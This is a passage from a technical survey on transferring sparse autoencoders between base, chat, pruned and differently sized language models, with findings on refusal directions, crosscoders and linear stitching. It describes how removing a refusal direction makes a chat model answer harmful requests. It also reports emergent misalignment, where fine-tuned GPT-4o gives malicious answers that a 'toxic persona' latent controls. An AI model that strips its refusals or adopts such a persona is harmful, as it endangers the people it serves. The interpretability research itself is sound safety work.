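| The Pile | Base version | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.61 |
| The Pile | Chat version | 1.70 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Chat responses | Base version | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Chat responses | Chat version | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

On the Pile, loss recovered was nearly the same for the base SAE (0.989) and the chat SAE (0.990), but the base SAE increased the loss and left variation unexplained by about a quarter more. It raised the loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat SAE, and left 39 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 31 per cent.

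The chat responses are the model's own answers to about 50 instructions. On these, both SAEs roughly tripled the loss, yet loss recovered was still above 0.97. Neither SAE's training data included conversations, so training on the right model was not enough to keep the loss low on chat.

These figures exclude activations with unusually large norms, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total and occur mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. An SAE from the other version of the model cannot reconstruct them. Including them lowered the base SAE's FVE in the chat model from 0.61 to 0.32.

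Lieberum and colleagues found much the same with Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs on three layers of the chat version and tested them, alongside the base SAEs, on 1,024 responses from the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but they compared less well on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

### Models that have moved too far

The first-generation Gemma 2B was the exception in the early tests. The SAE trained on its base version did not work on its chat version, and the weights of the two versions differed far more than is usual after fine-tuning.

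Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested base-model SAEs on a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems and a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. The average cosine similarity between each model's activations and those of its base model on the same text was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The base SAE performed reasonably well on the Mistral model and much worse on the Gemma model by almost every measure, although some individual latents still seemed to transfer.

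The Python model's developer started from Gemma's chat version, which had already diverged from the base model, so the two failures are not independent. Both may result from the same unusual round of fine-tuning. Comparing activations is still a sensible first check because it requires no SAE training.

### Newer models, and the effect of the text

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test in *Feature Drift* (2026) on six pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths of each base model, on 2 billion tokens of pre-training text. Then they changed the text and the model one at a time.

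Switching from pre-training text to conversations, while keeping the base model, raised FVU by about 5 per cent. Replacing the base model with the chat model added only another 2 to 3 per cent, so most of the increase came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 SAEs degraded very little in either step, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

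SAEs trained on the chat models and on conversations did about 9 per cent better than the transferred ones, even though they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. The gap would probably be wider with equal training.

Why does a base SAE work on a chat model at all? The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning barely moves the activations, but Galichin and colleagues found that this is not true everywhere. On roughly 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For those tokens they computed

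$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

averaging the errors above and below the line. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The latents active in the two models also differed: those active in both made up only 10 to 50 per cent of those active in either.

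The team concludes that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents fire, which it calls feature drift, and adds few new features. But the ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 does not rule out new features. It means that the part of the chat activation the SAE misses has 30 to 70 per cent of the squared length of the entire change from fine-tuning.

All six pairs date from 2024, and none includes a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence for reasoning models is only indirect. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ward and colleagues that base models already contain a direction that makes a model backtrack in its reasoning, and that training for reasoning amplifies it.

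### What a good loss figure can hide

Lieberum and colleagues suggest why the loss looks better than FVU. Fine-tuning may re-weight the base model's features and add some chat-specific ones that have little influence on next-word prediction. An SAE without latents for the new features would then reconstruct activations less well, but the model would still predict most words correctly.

Features with little influence on average loss can still have a large influence on behaviour. Suppose a missing feature decides whether the model refuses, and losing it raises the loss by 3 on the first token of one reply in a hundred. If replies are 200 tokens long, the average loss rises by 3 / 20,000, or 0.00015. That increase would be too small to notice in a table, even if the model now answered every harmful request.

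Refusal is a convenient test because researchers know where to look for it. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction largely controls it. They computed the direction as the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing $r$ from the activations stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

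Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, checked how well Gemma Scope's base SAEs preserve the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the base SAEs with copies trained further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed directions was 0.86 with the base SAE and 0.98 after the further training. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction can account for, which is 74 per cent with the base SAE and 96 per cent after the further training.

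The base SAEs and the further-trained ones had similar losses on text from the Pile, but the further-trained ones did better on the chat model's own responses. There, the loss was 0.30 without an SAE, 0.42 to 0.48 with the base SAEs and 0.32 to 0.34 with the further-trained ones. Yeo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for their purposes, and loss recovered was at least 0.98 in every case. But the further training made the increase in loss from using an SAE four to seven times smaller. Loss is a more useful warning when researchers measure it on the kind of text they care about.

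A reader may not find a latent labelled "refusal" even when the reconstruction is good. Galichin and colleagues picked the latents in their own base SAE that fired more strongly on harmful requests than on harmless ones in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then combined those latents' directions to approximate $r$. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with $r$, and 64 latents together reached 0.51.

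The approximation from 64 latents was nevertheless good enough to control whether the model refused. Removing it reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, as removing $r$ itself did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When the team instead chose 64 latents by their activity in the base model, only five were the same and the intervention largely failed. So the base dictionary contained the latents needed for refusal, but someone looking only at the base model would have missed most of them.

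### The text an SAE learns from

An SAE can represent refusal poorly even when it was trained on the same model it is used on. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one trained on web text from the Pile and the other on conversations. The web-text SAE could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few meaningful latents. Its most relevant latent was too broad and steered the model less effectively than the refusal direction did. The SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the direction better and had better latents for steering.

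This agrees with the split that Galichin and colleagues found between the effects of text and model. It also changes what counts as a failure of reuse. A base SAE may miss refusal because its training data contained no conversations, in which case a dedicated SAE trained on the same web text would miss it too.

A developer who plans to reuse a dictionary can include conversations in its initial training text. Galichin and colleagues cite evidence that an SAE trained on a base model with chat text can approximate the refusal direction. The extra text requires additional compute only once, whereas training a new SAE for every chat version requires more compute each time.

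### Latents that appear only after chat training

Better text cannot help if fine-tuning creates features that the base model doesn't have. To look for these, researchers use a crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced for comparing models in 2024. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of two models together. It gives each latent $j$ a single value $f_j$ but a separate direction for writing to each model:

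$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to almost nothing during training while $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ stays long, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this sign is often misleading. The original crosscoder keeps its latents sparse with a penalty of

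$$\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

which creates false chat-only latents in two ways. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction all the way to zero. The team calls this complete shrinkage.

The other problem is latent decoupling, where training splits a concept that both models share into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose the concept has value 1 and both models write it with a direction of length 1. One shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always fire together have a total penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. Because the penalties are equal, training may well produce the split, and the chat-only latent then looks like something that fine-tuning created.

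To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only latent they could detect in the base model's activations. They checked the crosscoder's reconstruction of those activations, where decoupled concepts should appear, separately from its reconstruction error, where shrunken concepts should appear. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder reported 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test.

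The team then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. Splitting a concept across two latents now uses two of these limited places instead of one. With this version, the team found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them were genuine. They include ones that respond to false statements by the user, to several kinds of request that the model refuses, and to questions about the model's own feelings. The latent for questions about feelings had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?".

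These latents also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 latents from the new crosscoder by how specific they were to the chat model, added the top half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of a response, this brought the predictions 50 per cent closer to those of the real chat model, compared with 6 per cent for the bottom half. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as its latents did.

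About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Yeo and colleagues likewise found that refusal latents are most active on the markers at the end of a request. Pre-training text has no such markers, so a base SAE gets little training on the positions where much of the chat behaviour arises.

The early counts of new features were too high, but the correct number is still unknown. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, the change Galichin and colleagues describe. The distinction matters for reuse because a base dictionary already has a latent for an old feature, even if the label no longer describes when it fires, but has none for a new feature.

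### Comparing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o

Applying one SAE to several versions of a model also makes the versions easy to compare, because each latent keeps the same number. OpenAI used this to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice on a subject such as car maintenance.

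The team trained one SAE with 2.1 million latents on a sample of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They applied it unchanged to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and compared each latent's average value on 44 test questions. For each of the 1,000 latents whose average rose most, they added its direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten latents had the strongest effect.

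The most important latent, named "toxic persona", fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

The latent was already more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0 per cent for misalignment on the behavioural test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

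This is probably the strongest case for reusing an SAE on fine-tuned models. The SAE did not have to capture everything, because the team needed only one relevant latent that was already in the dictionary. Wang and colleagues point out that the conditions were also favourable, since the team already knew about the behaviour, could elicit it easily, and compared models before and after brief fine-tuning. They expect that longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders.

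### Pruned and lower-precision models

Compression changes a model's weights without teaching it anything new. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested pruning, which sets the less important weights to zero. Their method, WANDA, scores the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

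where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ measures how strong that input is over a sample of text. A weight survives if it is large and its input is often active. They removed half of the weights in the attention and MLP parts of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

They then compared Gemma Scope's original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned Gemma model. They also pruned the original SAEs themselves. The FVE at layer 12 was:

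| Location | Original SAE | Original, 25% of weights removed | Original, 50% of weights removed | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.727 | 0.859 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.539 | 0.750 |

In the residual stream, the original SAE's FVE is less than 0.02 below the new SAE's. The original also raises the loss less, from 3.13 to 3.23, compared with 3.30 for the new SAE. The FVE gap is much larger for the MLP output, but that comparison may not be fair. The paper reports a loss without any SAE of 5.06 for the original SAE's test and 3.13 for the others, so the test conditions may have differed.

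Another test measured whether changing an SAE's latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. In the residual stream, the new SAE was better for facts about cities and the original was better for facts about Nobel laureates.

Pruning the SAE seems to add little. Gupte and colleagues emphasise that a pruned SAE performs about as well as a new one, but in their results the unpruned original does as well as the pruned SAE or better on most of these measures. Pruning makes the SAE smaller, but a user who only wants to read a pruned model can skip this step.

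Quantisation, another common way to compress a model, stores each weight with fewer bits. Gupte and colleagues leave it to future work. The closest result is from Lieberum and colleagues, who ran both Gemma 2 and its SAEs with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers and found a negligible effect on loss. This is only weak evidence that an SAE would still work on a quantised model, because quantised models often use 8 or 4 bits, where rounding errors are much larger.

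### Training an existing SAE a little further

Instead of applying an old SAE unchanged or training a new one, researchers can continue training the old SAE on the new model's activations, as Yeo and colleagues did. In the 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B, the base SAE was trained on another 5 million tokens from the Pile, run through the chat model, whereas the SAE trained from scratch had used 800 million. With the unusually long activations included, the base SAE's FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the SAE trained from scratch. The loss with the SAE in place fell from 1.84 to 1.81, compared with 1.78. This was a first attempt with untuned training settings.

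Five million tokens is less than 1 per cent of the text needed to train an SAE from scratch, and only slightly more than Ognev and colleagues used for each of their small dedicated SAEs. But the further training also changes the latents' directions, and the labels describe the latents as they were before it. The Mistral experiment did not test whether the latents were still interpretable.

Researchers can freeze the old latents and train a small extra dictionary on what those latents miss. If they change the old latents instead, they have to test the labels again. Scoring all 131,000 labels by fuzzing and detection with Llama 70B would cost about $1,700, based on the price Paulo and colleagues estimated.

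## Can a linear map carry a dictionary, or only its labels, to a different model?

Unlike a base model and its fine-tuned copy, two separately trained models have no coordinates in common, and their activation vectors may have different numbers of entries. Using one model's dictionary on the other therefore requires a map between the two spaces. The simplest candidate is a linear map, which multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and perhaps adds a constant vector.

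In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a linear map to move a whole SAE from a small model to a larger one. Puri and colleagues (2025) instead left the SAE on its original model and used a linear map to find and steer its labelled concepts in other models.

### Fitting a stitch between two models

Chen and colleagues worked with pairs of models from one family: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Both models in a pair split text into the same tokens, so every token has one activation $a$ in the smaller model and one activation $b$ in the larger. The team learned a map in each direction:

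$$T_\uparrow(a) = P_\uparrow a + c_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(b) = P_\downarrow b + c_\downarrow$$

A matrix plus a constant is an affine map, and a learned map between two models' activations is a stitch. Training adjusts both stitches together to minimise

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(a),\, b\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(b),\, a\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a)),\, a\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(b)),\, b\big)$$

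where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activation. The last two make a round trip end where it began, and the team gave them equal weight ($\alpha = 1$). A round trip from the larger model cannot be perfect, because the smaller model has fewer dimensions to hold the information. Training on next-word prediction would have been more direct but much more expensive, since every step would have to run through the remaining layers of both models.

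The team fixed a layer in the smaller model, then picked the layer of the larger model that matched it best by SVCCA, the measure Lan and colleagues used to compare dictionaries. For Gemma, this paired layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B model. The training text was 180,000 samples of web pages of up to 512 tokens each (128 for Gemma), with no special tokens.

To check a stitch, the team started a computation in one model and finished it in the other. GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium had a loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Gemma 2 2B followed by 9B had a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The reverse order, 9B followed by 2B, had a lower loss of 2.73.

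### Turning the small model's SAE into one for the large model

Suppose the smaller model has an SAE of the form

$$\mathrm{SAE}(a) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the rule that decides which latents fire, such as ReLU followed by TopK. To use it on the larger model, we can map the larger model's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Written out, these three steps are

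$$\begin{aligned}
T_\uparrow\big(\mathrm{SAE}(T_\downarrow(b))\big) &= P_\uparrow\Big[W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(P_\downarrow b + c_\downarrow) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}\Big] + c_\uparrow \\
&= \underbrace{P_\uparrow W_{\mathrm{dec}}}_{\text{new decoder}}\;\sigma\big(\underbrace{W_{\mathrm{enc}}P_\downarrow}_{\text{new encoder}}\,b + \underbrace{W_{\mathrm{enc}}c_\downarrow + b_{\mathrm{enc}}}_{\text{new encoder bias}}\big) + \underbrace{P_\uparrow b_{\mathrm{dec}} + c_\uparrow}_{\text{new decoder bias}}
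\end{aligned}$$

The last line is again an SAE that reads and writes activations of the larger model. This step needs no training once the stitches exist. The rule $\sigma$ acts on latent values and stays the same, so each latent keeps its index and can keep its label. The two matrices change the directions that the latents detect and write, while the constants affect only the biases.

For a small example, let the smaller model have two dimensions and the larger model three, and set all constants to zero. The maps are

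$$P_\downarrow = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_\uparrow = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each latent writes the direction it detects, and TopK keeps only one of them. The new encoder is

$$W_{\mathrm{enc}}P_\downarrow = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.6&0.8\\0.6&0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

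and the new decoder has the same three directions as its columns.

The down map turns the larger model's activation (3, 0.8, 4.4) into (3, 4). The three latents then have values 3, 4 and 5, so TopK keeps latent 3 and the SAE returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The up map turns that into (3, 2.4, 3.2). The new SAE produces the same result in one step. Its third latent has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 4.4 = 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) = (3, 2.4, 3.2).

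The reconstruction misses (0, −1.6, 1.2), and no other choice of latents would have recovered it. All three new directions are combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), so they lie in one plane, and the missing part is perpendicular to it. If the missing part were five times as large, the three latents would still have the values 3, 4 and 5. Adding more latents to the small SAE would not help, because the maps would place their directions in the same plane.

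The same limit applies at full size. A transferred SAE, however many latents it has, detects and writes directions only in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the smaller model. For Gemma, the limit is 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions.

### What the transferred SAE misses

The original SAE left 21 per cent of the variation in Gemma 2 2B unexplained. After transfer to the 9B model, it left 42 per cent unexplained there. The table shows the FVU and the increase in next-word loss for all three pairs. The round-trip row is the difference between the larger model's loss with and without a detour through the smaller model's space, calculated from the two losses that Chen and colleagues report.

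| | Pythia 70M to 160M | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma 2 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU, original SAE in the smaller model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| FVU, transferred SAE in the larger model | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Loss increase, original SAE in the smaller model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Loss increase, round trip without an SAE | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Loss increase, transferred SAE in the larger model | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

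Chen and colleagues offer the limited number of dimensions as a partial explanation. For GPT-2, it can explain only a small part, because the round trip goes through the same limited space and raises the loss by just 0.04. The original SAE raises the loss by 0.08 in its own model, but the two together raise it by 0.96. Pythia shows the same pattern. In Gemma, the combined increase of 0.85 is close to the sum of the separate increases.

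One possible reason, which the team did not test, is that the mapped activations differ from the ones the SAE was trained on. The round-trip terms reward the down map for preserving information that only the larger model has. The smaller model's SAE may have no latents for that information, so the reconstruction would lose it.

### A head start for training

The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, starting some from random weights and others from the transferred SAE. Those that started from the transferred SAE needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach around 90 per cent explained variance, even counting the computation used to fit the stitch. The team found a similar advantage with GPT-2 but did not test Gemma.

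The compute saving was estimated for two models from the same family. The estimate assumes that their activations are already on disk, so it leaves out the compute needed to produce them. For small dictionaries there was no gain, because fitting the stitch took more compute than the head start saved.

The transfer also requires an existing SAE for the small model. The compute needed to train an SAE depends on the number of entries in an activation, which grows much more slowly than the model. If training the Pythia 160M SAE from scratch takes 100 units of compute, the team estimates that the Pythia 70M SAE takes about 68 and the stitch about 1. Producing both SAEs with the transfer would take 118 to 138 units in total. That is 18 to 30 per cent less than the 168 needed to train both from scratch, but more than the 100 needed to train only the larger one. The method therefore suits a developer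 who is making SAEs for a whole family of models anyway, as Google did with Gemma Scope.

The advantage may also shrink in longer training runs, because the transferred SAE starts ahead but improves more slowly than one trained from random weights. The team fitted a rough curve in which reconstruction error falls as a power of computation. For Pythia, the exponent was 0.14 from the transferred start and 0.16 from random weights. For GPT-2, the exponents were 0.10 and 0.15. The transferred SAE also inherits the small SAE's dead latents, although the team had switched off the usual training term that revives them.

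Latents moved less from their starting directions when training began from the transferred SAE. This is encouraging for keeping the old labels, but Chen and colleagues did not score any labels after training.

### Probes and steering vectors

A stitch can also transfer single directions, such as a probe that detects a concept or a vector that steers the model towards one. The team tested probes on eight classification datasets with the Pythia pair. It picked the SAE latents that best separated the two classes in the 70M model, trained a classifier on them, and applied the same latents to the 160M model through the stitch. On most datasets, the original classifier did much better than one using random latents, but it did poorly on programming code and on identifying languages. When the team retrained only the classifier, keeping the same latents, it performed close to a probe built on the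 larger model's own SAE. The latents had evidently kept the information needed to separate the classes, even where the original classifier did poorly.

To test steering, the team computed a direction for each of 20 European languages, as the difference between a Gemma model's average activations on that language and on English. They moved each direction to the other Gemma model and checked how often that model answered 163 English prompts in the target language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for six of the 20.

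| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B model answered in the target language 32 per cent of the time with its own vectors and 22 per cent of the time with vectors from the 2B model. These averages are a poor guide to any one language, because transfer tended to work either almost fully or hardly at all. The 9B model's own vectors are also an unreliable standard for judging transfer, because they nearly failed for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, where the transferred vectors worked well.

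Languages that are common in the web text used to fit the stitch transferred better. This makes sense because the stitch minimises the average error, and directions that are rarely active in that text contribute little to that error. A user who cares about Czech, or any other rare subject, should probably include it in the text used to fit the stitch.

The team also tried steering the chat versions of Gemma to follow formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals. Transfer was weaker here, especially from the small model to the large one. The steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, just after the markers that separate the speakers' turns, and the stitch had not been trained on such markers. A map fitted on ordinary web text could fail to transfer refusal for the same reason.

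### Which latents transfer

To compare individual latents, Chen and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to the score of the actual next token, both in the original model and after transfer. They then correlated the two contributions over many tokens. A high correlation means a latent fires in similar places and pushes the prediction in a similar direction in both models.

They also divided the latents into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content words with unrelated ones. Latents that fired on the original and all five rewrites counted as structural, such as one for nouns after "the". The rest counted as semantic, such as one for geometric concepts. The method is imprecise, since a latent for the word "But" counts as structural if every version begins with "But".

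Structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents split into a group that transferred very well and a group that hardly transferred at all. The team gives an explanation similar to the one for languages, which is that structural latents fire more often and account for more of the variation, so the stitch is more likely to preserve them. This is a problem for reuse because the labels people most want to carry over usually describe meaning rather than grammar. Even if a transferred dictionary had a good average score, a user could not tell from it which semantic labels to trust.

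A latent that keeps its function after transfer can also gain another. Chen and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head, one unit of a layer's attention component, by directing the head's attention to the start of the text. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the latent did the same to one head but had the opposite effect on another.

### Aligning a new model with a labelled atlas

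Chen and colleagues could match activations token by token because their models shared a tokenizer. Puri and colleagues wanted to connect models from different families, whose tokenizers split text in different places, so their method, Atlas-Alignment, compares whole passages. Its dictionary, called the Concept Atlas, is a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and automatically written labels.

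The team runs the same passages, mostly single sentences, through Gemma and the new model. For each passage, it records only the highest value that each latent or unit reaches on any token, a step known as max-pooling. If a latent has the values 0, 7.1, 0 and 3.0 on the four tokens of a passage, its pooled value is 7.1. This gives two tables with one row per passage, $A_c$ for the atlas latents and $A_s$ for the new model's units, which may be neurons in an MLP layer or entries of the residual stream.

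A matrix $T$ then describes each unit of the new model as a combination of atlas latents. Puri and colleagues compared five ways to compute it. The best was Orthogonal Procrustes, which first scales every row of both tables to length 1 and then solves

$$\min_T \;\lVert A_s - A_c T^{\top} \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T T^{\top} = I$$

The expression on the left is the sum of squared errors. The condition on the right requires the rows of $T$ to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. When the two spaces have the same number of dimensions, $T$ can only rotate or reflect. Without the condition, the problem would be ordinary linear regression.

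To look for a concept, the user builds a concept query $q$, a list with one number per atlas latent. The simplest way is to search the labels, set the relevant latents to 1 and leave the others at 0. A user can also run example texts through Gemma and average the latents' values. The new model's units then get the scores

$$s = \hat{T}\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

where $\hat{T}$ is $T$ with its rows scaled to length 1. The units with the highest scores are the ones most closely aligned with the concept. For an atlas latent labelled "Chess-related terminology and figures", the best match in layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B was a neuron that fires on written chess moves. In layer 25 of the chat version, it was a neuron that fires on text about chess software.

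The list $s$ is also a direction in the new model's space, so the user can steer the model by adding a multiple $\lambda s$ to the activation and scaling the result back to the activation's original length.

### How well the translation keeps an atlas latent's meaning

The team tested the map with 100 random atlas latents and 500,000 new passages. For each latent, it ranked the passages by their similarity to the mapped direction in the new model, then checked whether the passages that activate the atlas latent ranked highest. Average precision measures this, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Orthogonal Procrustes scored between 0.36 and 0.49 for layers of GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1. The other four methods scored at most 0.24 in these comparisons, and a random ranking would score 0.046.

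A score of 0.4 is much better than chance, but the ranking still contains many mistakes. The measure also compares the new model with the atlas latent, not with its label. If the label describes the latent badly, the user's search will be less accurate than these numbers suggest.

The success of a near-rotation is surprising because Lan and colleagues' results suggested that a general linear map would work better. But Lan and colleagues compared how latents are arranged in two SAEs, whereas Puri and colleagues matched an SAE's latents with another model's units.

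### Retrieval, and the effect of filtering

The strongest result comes from a search for known neurons. Puri and colleagues used automatically written descriptions of neurons in layer 19 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, GPT-4o mini wrote 20 texts that fit the description. They ran these texts through Gemma, averaged the atlas latents' values into a query, and mapped the query to Llama. If the map works, the described neuron should score highest.

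The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives the right neuron 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then averages these scores. Orthogonal Procrustes scored 0.97, so the right neuron came first in well over 90 per cent of cases. The larger atlas gave the same result.

This score applies to only 454 neurons, about 3 per cent of the 14,336 in that layer. The team kept a neuron only if its description scored above 0.75 on automated tests and the 20 texts activated that neuron most strongly in Llama. This filtering is reasonable, because a failed search can't show whether the map works if the description is wrong. But it also removes the hard cases, such as neurons that fire in several unrelated contexts and neurons whose concept another neuron represents more strongly. The score of 0.97 therefore measures how well the map finds neurons that are already easy to identify,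 not how often a search for an arbitrary concept would succeed.

Each neuron was probably also ranked against fewer candidates than in a real search. The paper gives 0.015 as the score for random guessing, which matches a ranking of 454 candidates. For a ranking of all 14,336 neurons, the random score would be about 0.0007. A user who searches a whole layer therefore has about 30 times as many wrong neurons to rule out.

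### Why ordinary regression gets worse with more data

Regression, which is the same calculation without the condition on $T$, behaved strangely in this test:

| Passages used to fit the map | Retrieval score, regression | Retrieval score, Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Puri and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but the way regression sets its weights suggests a cause. Suppose two atlas latents nearly always fire together. On one passage both have the value 1 and a neuron in the new model has the value 2. On another, the latents have the values 1 and 1.1 and the neuron has 1.5. The only weights that fit both passages exactly are 7 and −5:

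$$7 \times 1 - 5 \times 1 = 2, \qquad 7 \times 1 - 5 \times 1.1 = 1.5$$

The weights become 0.81 and −0.58 when scaled to length 1. A search for the second latent's concept would therefore rank this neuron near the bottom, even though the neuron and that latent were active on the same passages. The regression used a tiny difference between the latents to fit a change in the neuron that may have nothing to do with either. If the fit requires weights of length 1, as in Procrustes, the best ones are about 0.71 and 0.71, which correctly associate the neuron with both latents.

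This can happen often, because an SAE has many latents that rarely fire and many that nearly always fire together. With 10,000 passages and about 16,000 latents, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and common software returns the set with the smallest norm. That may have accidentally protected the regression from large weights. With more passages, more of the rare latents fire at least a few times, and the regression can give them large weights to reduce the error slightly.

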